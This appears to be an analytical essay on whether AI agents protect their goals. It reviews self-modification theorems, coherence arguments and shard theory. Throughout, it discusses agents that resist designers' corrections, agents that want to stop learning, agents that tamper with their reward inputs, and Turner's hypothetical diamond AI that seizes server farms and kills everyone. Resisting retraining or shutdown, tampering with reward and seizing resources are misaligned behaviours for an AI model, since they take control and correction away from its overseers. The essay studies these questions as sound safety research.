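- An *ignorant* agent maximizes the expected sum of γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(*h*ₖ). It scores everything with its present function, but it predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing its acts whatever it did to itself.
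- A *realistic* agent maximizes the same sum as the ignorant agent but predicts that its later acts will come from whatever policy it has by then.

A small example, with figures that do not come from the paper, shows how much this choice matters. A machine that values only paperclips can keep its utility function or switch to one that values only staples. If it keeps its function, it will make 100 paperclips. If it switches, it will make 5 paperclips before the change takes effect and 500 staples afterwards. Each function assigns one unit of utility to each item it values.

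| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 100 | 5 | Keep |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
| Hedonistic | 100 | 500 | Switch |

The realistic agent foresees the staples but gives them no value. The ignorant agent also gives them no value, but it doesn't foresee them, so it expects 100 paperclips either way. The hedonistic agent counts the 500 staples because it will value them by the time they exist. All three begin with the same utility function, so having a function that values paperclips does not by itself determine whether an agent will protect that function.

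Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each agent. A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives every situation the highest possible score, after which nothing it does in the world can change its utility. They imagine a chess-playing agent that sends its moves through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it send a command to make its utility function always return 1. The hedonistic agent sends the command and stops caring about chess. In the worst case, it still cares about surviving so that it can keep receiving the highest score.

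For an ignorant agent, self-modification makes no difference to expected value, so it may modify itself and do serious damage by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will move only to policies that are also optimal by its original utility function. The proof proceeds one step at a time. If a possible next policy would do worse than the original one after some observation, adopting it has a lower expected value, because the agent gives every observation some chance of occurring. The agent therefore doesn't adopt it.

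Hibbard (2011) had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* that, under some usual assumptions, agents will not choose to modify their utility functions. According to Everitt and colleagues, his result shows only that some optimal policy makes no modifications, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their own result covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties.

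"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modification and evaluates the future with its current utility function. The paper's theorem about realistic agents, which meet both conditions, supports the "if". The paper supports the "only if" by showing that the two other designs it considers fail, but it does not prove the claim for every possible design.

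### What the theorem leaves out

A realistic agent would still change its goal if offered enough in return. Suppose a customer offers the paperclip machine 300 paperclips, but only if it first switches to valuing staples. Under its present utility function, switching is now worth 305 paperclips and keeping the goal is worth 100, so it switches. The theorem excludes such offers by assuming *modification-independence*: neither the utility function nor what the agent expects to observe may depend on how it has modified itself. Threats, promises and goals about one's own goals all break this assumption. The theorem therefore covers the argument only when most of Omohundro's and Bostrom's exceptions are ruled out.

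The theorem guarantees that the agent will keep performing well by its original utility function, but it allows the function itself to change. The paperclip machine could adopt a function that also values staples, as long as this never led it to make fewer paperclips. (The barnacles in the 2013 proof can do more damage, because the criterion there doesn't compare outcomes.) The guarantee also covers only what the agent actually does, so a later policy may act badly after actions that the agent would never take.

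An agent that protects its utility function can still manipulate the information that goes into it. The chess agent's utility is the reward it receives. A realistic version would leave that function alone, but the theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to send a high reward after every move. Omohundro discusses a similar robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is a high count, it can simply increase the number, so he recommends a goal about what happens in the world.

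Whether the theorem requires an explicit utility function depends on the version. In one version, the agent can replace its utility function, so the function must be a separate part of the agent. In the other, the agent can replace its policy, and the theorem requires only that the first policy be optimal according to some utility function, which the agent needn't contain. A perfect lookup table would meet this requirement. But the table would have to include the right choice of successor in every situation, so the theorem already assumes the behavior that the argument was meant to predict.

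If an agent cannot modify itself, we can easily find a utility function that makes its policy optimal. Everitt and colleagues point out that we can always assign full utility to whatever act the policy would take. This method works for any trained game-playing network, but we can't use it to predict how the network would choose among successors, because the network has never made such a choice.

Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this framework, because a program that adjusts its moves with experience still follows a single policy that maps its whole history to its next act. The model also leaves out changes that people make to the agent, although Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist its designers if they try to correct a badly specified utility function. They also expect an agent to want to stop learning if its designers intend its initial utility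 function to change as it learns what they value. Similarly, they expect an agent that explores by sometimes acting at random to want to stop exploring, because a random act usually has a lower expected utility than the act it would otherwise choose.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for reasons. Bostrom's thesis covers agents with almost any final goal, so its defenders can appeal only to means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has.

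Suppose the road machine accepts the update on Monday, after laying all the road planned for that day. On Tuesday it lays none, but by then it no longer has the goal of building a road. It never neglects the work that its goal at the time requires.

The natural reply is that the machine fails on Monday, when it accepts the update. Its goal is still the road, and it can't achieve that goal without refusing the update. If it had thrown its tools into a river on Monday, nobody would excuse it because the work didn't suffer until Tuesday. A defender of the timing problem can answer that a machine without tools still has the goal on Tuesday and fails to achieve it, whereas a machine that has lost the goal isn't failing at any goal it has. The disagreement is about whether to assess a choice by the goals the agent has when it chooses or by those it will have when the consequences arrive.

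The defender's answer seems to prove too much. It also implies that a machine makes no mistake if it lets someone scrap it on Monday, since it has no goals on Tuesday, even if it could have prevented this without giving anything up. It is also hard to see why the later goals should matter when the present goal is simply that a road exists, regardless of who wants it or when. For goals of this kind, the reply looks stronger than the objection.

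Even so, the objection exposes a gap in the usual argument, which assumes that an agent judges the future by its present goal. This is an assumption about how the agent works, and high intelligence alone does not guarantee it. The hedonistic and the realistic agent are equally good at maximizing what they maximize. They choose differently because they evaluate the future differently, and becoming better at finding means would not turn one into the other. An agent that judges the future by its present goal will protect that goal, whether or not philosophers would call it irrational to do otherwise, but an extremely capable agent that evaluates the future in another way might let its goal go.

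### Agents that choose imperfectly

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always makes the best choice. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents whose choices are only nearly the best. An *ε-optimizer* chooses acts whose expected value is at most ε below the maximum. It stays that close to the best in every situation if it can't modify itself, but a small error at the start can grow exponentially if it can.

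The growth comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at the first step, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε at the start may choose modifications that make it lose as much as ε / γᵗ⁻¹ at step *t*. The loss cannot exceed 1 / (1 − γ), the most that the agent can lose.

With γ = 0.9, for example, an agent can gain or lose at most 10 from any point on. If ε is 0.1, or 1 per cent of that, the possible loss grows to about 1 after 22 steps and reaches the full 10 after 44. With γ = 0.99, which gives more weight to the future, and the same ε, the possible loss takes about 690 steps to reach its maximum of 100. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent's loss can come within a factor of γ of this bound, so a more careful proof could not lower it much.

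An agent can also ruin its performance in situations that it considers unlikely. With the same γ of 0.9 and ε of 0.1, suppose that a warning light will come on with a probability of 1 per cent. The agent adopts a new policy that works perfectly if the light stays off and earns nothing from then on if it comes on. The failure costs 9 units in discounted terms, but the expected loss is only 0.09, which is within the permitted error. (The paper's own version of this example attaches the failure to the likely observation, which must be a slip.)

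Errors of knowledge, by contrast, cause losses whose bound doesn't grow over time. An agent with such errors maximizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step, and γ is again 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 out of a possible 10 from any point on. It never chooses a modification that looks worse according to its current utility function and beliefs, so it preserves its slightly wrong function as reliably as it would have preserved the right one.

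In the earlier example of two acts worth 10 and 6, an agent gained by overriding an unreliable later self. An ε-optimizer faces the danger that the unreliable self also chooses the modifications. The agent in this model never changes its utility function and evaluates the future realistically, yet its later policy may serve that function badly. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument gives an agent a reason to protect its goal but does not show that the agent will succeed.

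Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that not every such agent will deteriorate like this. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human can correct it. They also leave open whether an agent that could reason accurately about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

### Self-improvement that undermines learning

An agent can also keep its utility function but lose the ability to learn what would increase its utility. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025), first titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, studies an agent that revises how it learns. The agent makes a revision when it can prove, given its limited evidence, that doing so immediately increases its utility. The *utility-learning tension* is the mismatch between this test and the conditions that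 make learning reliable.

In their example, the agent sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility. A polynomial of degree 19 can separate any 20 points in any way, even if their labels are random. An agent with 20 examples and a polynomial of that degree can therefore always fit them perfectly, so a perfect fit gives it no reason to expect that it will classify the next point correctly. Each increase in degree may have looked like an improvement when the agent made it.

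Wang and colleagues prove that an agent remains guaranteed to learn from enough examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if there is a limit on the capacity of all the models its revisions could reach. Capacity here is roughly the number of points that the models can label in every possible way. They propose accepting a revision only if it improves performance on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the number of examples.

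This agent considers only its immediate utility, so it lacks the foresight that the argument for goal protection requires. The Gödel machine counts utility over its whole future, so it would reject a revision that damaged its learning if it could prove that the damage outweighed the gain. Wang and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, but it shows that an agent can also become hard to correct without protecting a goal.

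*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper, develops this possibility. Human feedback works only if an AI system can learn from it. The feedback stops working if the system has revised itself so that it can no longer generalize from a limited number of corrections to new cases. Such a system might keep behaving as before without ever having foreseen a change to its goals or judged one by its present goals. A designer who saw only its behaviour could mistake this for deliberate resistance.

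It is unclear how often this would happen. Wang and colleagues show when an agent loses a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. An agent without that guarantee may still learn well from the data it receives. Large neural networks, for example, can often fit randomly labelled examples perfectly, yet they usually do well on new examples when trained on real labels.

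## Whether coherent behaviour supplies the missing utility function

A learned network may have no stored utility function, but by one common argument this makes little difference. The argument is that if no utility function fits an agent's choices, someone could offer it a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. A sufficiently capable agent would avoid such losses, so it would behave as if it maximized expected utility. Results about utility maximizers would then apply to it regardless of how it works inside.

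### What the theorem delivers

The best-known theorem behind this argument, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences between lotteries, which give outcomes with stated probabilities. Thornley (2023) lists its four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems*. Here *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z means a lottery that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise.

- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
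- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, then it strictly prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any Z and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it strictly prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

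The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected *u*.

An observer can construct *u* from the agent's choices. Suppose a machine prefers a paved road to a footpath and a footpath to nothing. The observer sets *u*(road) = 1 and *u*(nothing) = 0, then offers the machine a choice between a certain footpath and a gamble that gives a road with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. If the machine switches from the footpath to the gamble when *p* passes 0.3, then *u*(footpath) = 0.3. An even chance of a footpath or nothing therefore has a utility of 0.15, and the axioms imply that the machine is indifferent between that lottery and a 15 per cent chance of a road.

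The 0.3 marks only where the machine's choices switch, whatever mechanism produces them. The theorem derives *u* as a description of the machine's preferences, but doesn't show that any part of the machine corresponds to *u*. It also assumes preferences between all possible lotteries, whereas an observer of a trained network sees only some of its choices.

### Avoiding sure losses without a utility function

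None of the four axioms refers to trades or losses, so defenders of the argument need to show that an agent that violates an axiom can be exploited. This is easy to show for circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller, who would pay for every leg of a journey that ends where it began. It is harder to show for an agent that violates completeness.

Suppose the road machine has no preference between plan A, which gives 10 kilometres of road and destroys a house, and plan B, which gives 8 kilometres and spares the house. If it were indifferent, adding 100 metres of road to either plan would make it prefer that plan. But if, as before, its tendencies don't determine how much road would make up for destroying a house, it may still have no preference after the addition. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and Completeness rules it out.

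Now let A⁻ be plan A with 100 metres less road. A trader offers to swap A for B, then B for A⁻. The machine has no preference against either swap, but if it makes both, it loses 100 metres of road and gains nothing. Thornley, who takes this sequence from the philosophers Ruth Chang and Johan Gustafsson, points out that the machine's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it refuses A⁻ and keeps B. He argues that the rule protects an agent from every such series of trades. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee both the trades and its own later choices, the rule also never makes it act against a preference.

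This machine avoids sure losses, but no utility function represents its preferences. Any such function would have to assign A a higher value than A⁻, so B's value could not equal both.

Thornley checked the other theorems that writers on AI safety had cited. Two of them, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, derive a representation from axioms, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's does. Cox's theorem and the "Dutch book" arguments about sure losses from bets concern degrees of belief and don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects maximizing expected utility with avoiding any policy that another beats in some circumstances and matches in the rest. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility maximization from avoiding vulnerabilities and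 overlooked Completeness.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had criticized coherence arguments earlier, objected to Thornley's title in the comments. He argued that every theorem has conditions, and he proved a small one: if an agent has a price for moving between any two possible worlds, and nobody can extract money from it through a series of moves that ends where it began, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley replied that ruling out cycles is much less than establishing a utility function. Shah agreed that no theorem derives a utility function from avoiding such losses alone, though he thought it odd to define a coherence theorem that way.

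Thornley's argument shows that an agent with preferential gaps can avoid exploitation, but it doesn't show that a trained network will learn to do so. His rule depends on memory, which creates a problem for successors that he does not discuss. Suppose the machine swaps A for B on Monday, and on Tuesday it is replaced by a successor with the same preferences but no record of Monday. When the trader offers A⁻, the successor may accept. To prevent this, the parent would have to pass on its record of rejected options as well as its preferences.

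### Functions that score whole histories

Shah's earlier criticism was that any behaviour fits some utility function, because one can assign full utility to whatever the agent would do, a method Everitt and colleagues also mention. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, applies this method to a creature that only lies on the ground and twitches, and finds that it maximizes its utility function perfectly.

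The same method makes the circular traveller coherent. If outcomes are whole histories, being in Memphis after a round trip differs from having stayed there, and the traveller may prefer the round trip. Grace points out that people who pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home needn't have lost anything they cared about, since they may have wanted to visit Paris.

Shah and Thornley can both be right. Shah starts from an agent's behaviour and finds a utility function for every agent, since an agent always does something. Thornley starts from an agent's preferences, which may have gaps, and describes agents without a utility function. When the road machine gives up A and keeps B, an observer can write down a function that scores this sequence highest, but that function implies a preference between A and B that the machine doesn't have.

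The original argument therefore succeeds only in a form too weak to be useful. An agent can avoid sure losses without having a utility function over outcomes such as roads and houses. Every agent does have a utility function over whole histories, but an observer cannot use this fact to predict what the agent will do.

### A pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that a utility function can be found for any behaviour, but argues that coherence still affects which behaviours are likely. In her view, an agent's coherence depends on its internal preferences as well as its behaviour.

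She imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week for evening-only access, which is less than the original $5 bought. An observer could describe the program as liking to agree to offers. But if it actually prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

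Grace sees three ways such losses could make agents more coherent: an agent may correct itself, its makers or a selection process may correct it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. She expects a corrected agent to resemble the original. For example, a creature that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls will probably settle on a rate such as 12, and is unlikely to end up wanting a particular series of twitches. She thinks the corrected agent would pursue outcomes more forcefully because it would no longer work against itself.

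She presents these expectations as guesses and doesn't know how strong the pressure is, since humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also doubts that coherence arguments apply directly to a creature that tends to behave in certain ways but has nothing else like preferences, although its makers might still want to correct it. Her doubt matters for learned networks because researchers don't know how closely the networks' distributed values resemble preferences in her sense.

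Grace's argument gives some reason to expect later versions of an agent to have something closer to a utility function. But the correction changes the agent's values, as it does in Omohundro's claim that agents will make their goals explicit. A rate of 11 or 14 would have been as coherent as 12, so coherence alone does not determine which utility function would be faithful to the agent's original tendencies.

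### Expected value without a function over worlds

An agent can also maximize expected value without a utility function in the usual sense. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski rejects the view that a rational agent's preferences must come from a computable function that assigns a number to each complete physical description of the world. Under that view, an agent that cares about beauty needs a function that detects beauty in an arrangement of particles.

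He starts instead from a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed. The agent assigns a probability P and an expected value V directly to events it can think about, such as "the road reaches the coast". It never has to evaluate a complete world, but its values must fit together. If A and B cannot both happen, then:

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

For example, if a coastal route has a 30 per cent probability and a value of 10, and an inland route has a 10 per cent probability and a value of 6, then "one of the two routes gets built" has a value of (3 + 0.6) / 0.4 = 9.

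Demski illustrates what this allows with a button worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. No program can calculate this utility from an endless daily record without a press, because the press might always come on the next day. But the agent can estimate the value of waiting. If it thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of eventually pressing the button, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so it should press now and get 10.

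Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, which drops the utility function and keeps only estimates that are hard to exploit through bets. But if delay brings some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing it will eventually press it. A reviewer of the post doubted that agents need uncomputable utilities, and thought Demski had not shown how an agent should revise its values as its understanding of the world changes.

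His proposal bears on the 2025 theorems because utility enters their proofs only through conditional expectations, such as the utility the agent expects if it takes an act. An agent with suitably coherent estimates could apparently meet the theorems' assumptions without storing a utility function over worlds. A network that has learned to estimate how well things will go is closer to such an agent than to one with a table of utilities. But the estimates have to be the agent's own, and the agent has to choose by them, neither of which is guaranteed by an observer's as-if utility function.

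### The always-retrained agent

Suppose engineers offer the road machine a new goal every month, and it always accepts. It builds roads in January, bridges in February and tunnels in March. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that this is coherent because the machine could have a utility function that rates this history higher than any other. For example, the machine maximizes a function that assigns 1 to its actual history and 0 to all others.

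Under this description, the machine's goal never changes, because its January, February and March versions all maximize U. A machine that refused every retraining offer would maximize a different function equally well. Because an as-if function over histories is compatible with any change of goals, the claim that an agent will preserve its utility function is true of both machines, and we can't use it to predict whether either will accept the next retraining.

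The formal results exclude U through their assumptions. Under the Policy Fairness assumption of Demski and colleagues, a machine that only pretended to accept the February update and then built the same bridges must score the same as one that accepted it. But U can give the first machine 0 and the second 1. Everitt and colleagues exclude U by assuming modification-independence. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes research of this kind as taking the evaluation of outcomes as given, so such research can't be used to find out how a trained network evaluates them.

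The obvious repair is to let the function score only outcomes, such as whether a road reaches the coast by December. A machine that maximizes this function will refuse the bridge update if it expects the update to leave the road unfinished. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a similar assumption. Its agent has a utility function over final outcomes and follows a strategy with the highest expected utility in every decision tree built from those outcomes. The agent may rank the outcomes in any order, but it must use the same ranking for all its decisions.

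Whether the road machine has such a function is an empirical question. Before the first offer of an update, two functions might fit everything it has done. One scores whether the road exists in December, and the other how far the machine has achieved whatever goal the engineers last installed. Both concern outcomes, and they agree about every choice of gravel and gradient, but the first implies that the machine will refuse the update and the second that it will accept. An observer needs evidence of how the machine responds to retraining to tell them apart. Tests of whether a language model's ordinary preferences are coherent may not provide that evidence.

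### What the agent has to know about itself

Finding an outcome function that fits all of an agent's choices isn't enough for an observer to apply Theorem 3, which also requires the agent to be certain that its later acts will maximize expected utility. Demski and colleagues' notation separates what the agent can express about itself from what an outsider can express about it. In the agent's calculations, the symbol for its policy means roughly "what I do", and special quotation marks show where the mathematician has inserted an outside description. The assumption about the agent's decision procedure is written in the agent's language, so an observer's knowledge of that procedure can't satisfy it.

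An agent can choose perfectly without this knowledge. In the earlier choice between acts worth 10 and 6, an agent that expected to err 20 per cent of the time valued locking in the better act at 0.8 more than leaving the choice open. Suppose a network also expects to err that often but would in fact always choose the better act. It would still give up 0.5 units of value to lock that act in. An observer who accounts for this false belief can still describe the network as maximizing expected utility, but the network strictly prefers to modify itself, contrary to the theorem's conclusion.

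Weakening the requirement of certainty doesn't remove this problem. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unverified manuscript, instead requires errors about decision procedure to shrink over time, and these are errors in the agent's own probabilities.

An as-if function can therefore serve some of the results but not others:

| Result | Is an as-if function enough? | What else the result needs |
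|---|---|---|
| 2013 tiling proof | No | A goal sentence and a criterion of action that requires proofs about it |
| Löbian obstacle | Irrelevant | Only a criterion of action that requires proof, and trust in a successor's proofs |
| Gödel machine | No | A utility function specified in the machine's axioms |
| 2025 Theorem 1 | Yes, if it makes the whole policy optimal | Policy Fairness |
| 2025 Theorem 2 | Possibly, if it fits each separate choice | Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, which involves the agent's expectations about its own acts |
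| 2025 Theorem 3 | No | The agent's certainty that it maximizes expected utility, and four other assumptions |
| Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents that change their policy | Yes, if it makes the first policy optimal | Modification-independence |
| Omohundro and Bostrom's argument | No | An agent that judges forecasts by its present goal and can act on the judgment |

Even where an as-if function is enough, it must already fit the agent's responses to offers of self-modification, as the perfect lookup table did. Theorem 1 can still rule out some descriptions. Suppose a network gives up some road to modify itself, although it could have behaved the same way afterwards without the modification. Then no function that values road and satisfies Policy Fairness can make the network's whole policy optimal. An observer who had described the network as maximizing such a function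 would have to drop that description, however well it fitted the network's other choices.

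## Whether values held as dispositions can judge a successor

An observer who has seen only a network's ordinary choices can't tell whether it will accept a change of goal. If the network's values are distributed, no stored scoring rule determines whether it accepts the change, so it has to evaluate the change using its trained tendencies.

### What shard theory claims

Shard theory began as an account of how people come to value things. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In one of their examples, a friend's smile activates a person's reward system, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. These thoughts become a shard, which influences the person's decisions in similar situations. If reinforcement learning affects neural networks in the same way, it leaves behind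 many such influences and no copy of the reward rule.

A shard doesn't have to be a small agent with plans of its own. *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, a summary by LawrenceC, compares the influence of shards to bids submitted to a shared planner. Suppose a baby has often drunk juice after a memory of juice came to mind. Reinforcement makes the juice shard more likely to bring up that memory at useful moments. By default, the shard doesn't search for new methods, and the baby is no more likely to try a new way of getting juice than to take any other random action.

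The agent as a whole can still plan by consequences. Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, argues that shards can direct a powerful search because they draw on the agent's predictive world model and its general ability to plan. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI with a strong diamond shard. The AI takes over server farms because its world model predicts that this will lead to diamonds, although training never rewarded it for anything similar. The context determines which shards are active, and those shards favour plans according to their predicted results.

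Filan (2023) introduced an interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimize a coherent utility function or follow a mishmash of desires that depend on context. An agent of the kind Turner describes could do some of both. For example, it might plan carefully to get diamonds until someone switches on a video game, then plan just as carefully to get high scores.

Part of the theory is nearly true by definition. If "shard" means any set of computations that training has reinforced, then every network trained by reinforcement learning has shards. The claims more open to refutation are that these computations are active only in some contexts, that they are largely separate from one another, and that they act through a planner. Turner guesses that the theory will fit AI systems, but he leaves the question to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside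 networks. He rates the behavioural evidence he cites, from videos of networks that learned the wrong goal, as weak to moderate.

### What a disposition needs in order to judge

Suppose that engineers offer the road machine a successor. To judge it, the machine must predict what the successor will do, which requires predicting the situations it will meet and which tendencies will be active in them. Turner gives the example of a person who wants pretzels only when near a bag of them. If there is a bag by the front door, the person must foresee that it will trigger the desire in order to predict correctly whether they will leave the house without eating any.

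The machine's dispositions also have to respond to the forecast if they are to affect its choice of successor. Suppose it has a reflex that turns the wheels when a house appears in front of its camera. A forecast that the successor will flatten a village doesn't trigger this reflex, because no house is in front of the camera. The reflex could affect the decision only if thinking about flattened houses also triggered it.

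Turner describes a human disposition that does respond to forecasts. He considers looking for a trick to make his future self give the highest possible rating to how much time he spends with friends. He predicts that he would end up daydreaming instead of seeing them, so his present liking for their company counts against the plan. The most demanding premise of the argument for goal protection is that an agent judges the future by its present goal. Turner's example satisfies this premise without requiring a stored utility function.

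However, a forecast may activate only part of a value. In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt (2025) describes someone who sees an old friend and feels a warmth that soon fades, because nothing draws the two back into their former habits of being together. The friendship includes both the emotion and the habits. tsvibt concludes that a human value, as things stand, is not a single piece of brain matter, concept or plan, but allows that a mind with a cleaner design might keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking. If a network's values are like human ones, it might approve a successor because the forecast triggers the right response, even though the successor lacks the habits that made the value effective.

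When an agent's dispositions favour different successors, something has to determine which one it chooses. That could be an explicit rule or just the way the network's computations combine.

### Two dispositions and one successor

An invented example shows how much depends on the way the disagreement is settled. The road machine has one disposition to spare houses and another to lengthen the road, and forecasts are scored on each. The present system scores 6 on both. The proposed successor, whose written objective is "build as much road as possible", scores 2 on the house disposition and 10 on the road disposition.

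| Rule for combining the scores | Present system | Successor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dispositions must agree to a change | 6 and 6 | 2 and 10 | Keep the present system |
| Fixed weights: houses 0.4, road 0.6 | 6 | 6.8 | Choose the successor |
| Fixed weights: houses 0.6, road 0.4 | 6 | 5.2 | Keep the present system |

Adding the two dispositions' scores with fixed weights, such as 0.4 and 0.6, gives something very close to a single utility function. The machine then chooses or rejects successors just as a machine that stored this function would.

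The rule that both must agree is different, because it isn't based on a single function. It leaves the machine with incomplete preferences of the kind Thornley describes. The machine keeps the present system because the two dispositions don't agree on a change, not because it ranks the successor lower. If the system that scores 2 and 10 had been in place first, the same two dispositions would have led the machine to keep that one.

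Even so, the machine refuses a successor that would sacrifice houses for road. As long as its forecasts are right and each new version has the same dispositions and the same rule, no change it approves will lower either score. This is a limited form of tiling, and it doesn't require a single utility function. It protects what the dispositions favour, but not necessarily the dispositions themselves. The machine would approve a successor that scored 7 and 8 but had a written objective instead, and that successor would judge later changes by its written objective.

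Shards don't have fixed weights, because context changes how active they are. Suppose the road disposition has a weight of 0.6 on the building site and 0.4 in the village. The machine will approve the successor on the site and reject it in the village, even though its forecast is the same in both places. An engineer who wanted approval could get it by asking on the site.

Repeated offers make this worse, because the machine only has to approve once, and the successor's written objective doesn't change with the context. If the machine is in a road-favouring context on one day in ten, at random, and the engineer repeats the offer every day, the chance that it refuses for a whole month is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.

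A machine that can foresee its own shifts could guard against them. In the village, refusing the successor is worth 0.8 more than accepting it, so the machine has a reason to prevent its later self from accepting on the site. On the site the difference is reversed, so the machine has an equally strong reason to prevent its village self from interfering. The outcome may then depend on which context comes first.

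### Why a goal should become fixed at all

In many arguments about advanced AI, people assume that this problem will not arise. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes the usual picture, in which an AGI has one final goal and nothing that happens inside the AGI can change it. An outermost process, which nostalgebraist calls a wrapper, pursues the goal and decides when to use abilities such as playing chess or devising proofs. nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect training to produce a wrapper.

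Whether values held as dispositions can judge a successor is a separate question from whether preferences are consistent. A road machine could have consistent preferences on Monday and different, equally consistent ones on Tuesday. nostalgebraist found that the arguments about consistency relied on the assumption that preferences stay the same over time.

People are the main counterexample. They became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper, and they often allow or even welcome changes in their goals. They can also plan across very different activities. In an example that nostalgebraist quotes from Yudkowsky, someone wins a chess tournament, uses the prize money to rent a car, and drives it to the supermarket for milk. A person can plan these steps without having one goal that governs the rest of their life. nostalgebraist accepts that an agent with a wrapper would resist changes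 to its goal, but this resistance doesn't explain how the agent got the wrapper. An AGI without a wrapper might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion, as people are.

One reply is that goals needn't start out fixed, because agents with changing goals have a reason to fix them. Suppose the road machine wants a road on odd days and a canal on even days, and it spends each day digging up the previous day's work. It would get more road and more canal if it stopped undoing its work. The odd-day and even-day versions would each prefer to make their own goal permanent, but both might prefer a permanent compromise to continuing as they are. This requires each version to care about what happens on the other's days. A machine that on odd days wanted only to lay stones that day would have no reason to negotiate.

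*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that a greedy training process, one that always moves towards a better score, eventually produces an agent that pursues the training target at the expense of everything else. On this account, any other goal will sooner or later distract the agent and lower its score, so training will remove that goal. The correction is stronger for more distracting goals.

This argument assumes that training eventually finds and corrects every distraction. In the discussion of LawrenceC's summary, a critic imagined that AlphaStar, a network that plays the strategy game StarCraft, could earn a million extra points of reward by triggering a glitch with 300 precise actions. Training reinforces only what the network does, and the network would almost certainly never stumble on that sequence in a realistic amount of time. It could therefore finish training able to play very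 well but still far from maximizing its reward. LawrenceC thinks the pressure towards behaviour aimed at the reward grows as training covers more kinds of task, because fewer things other than the reward itself will match it on all of them. LawrenceC considers such behaviour quite likely by default, but "nowhere near inevitable".

A later reader of nostalgebraist's post doubted that very different systems would all be drawn towards a fixed goal. The reader objected to predicting how AI systems will act without regard to their training data, which has mattered enormously for every AI system so far. The reader also expected any such pull to be tiny compared with that of goals people deliberately specify.

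The arguments from compromise and from training imply different goals. If an agent fixes its own goal by compromise, the result should reflect the dispositions it had at the time, whereas if training removes every distraction, the result should reflect the training target. The agent uses its dispositions to judge a successor only in the first case.

### The diamond dispute

Turner's diamond story describes such a compromise in detail. He stresses that he invented the specifics and that the story isn't his best guess about how AGI will arrive. He means it to show that simple training could produce an AI that makes a great many diamonds. Because diamonds are the only aim, he accepts an ending in which that AI kills everyone.

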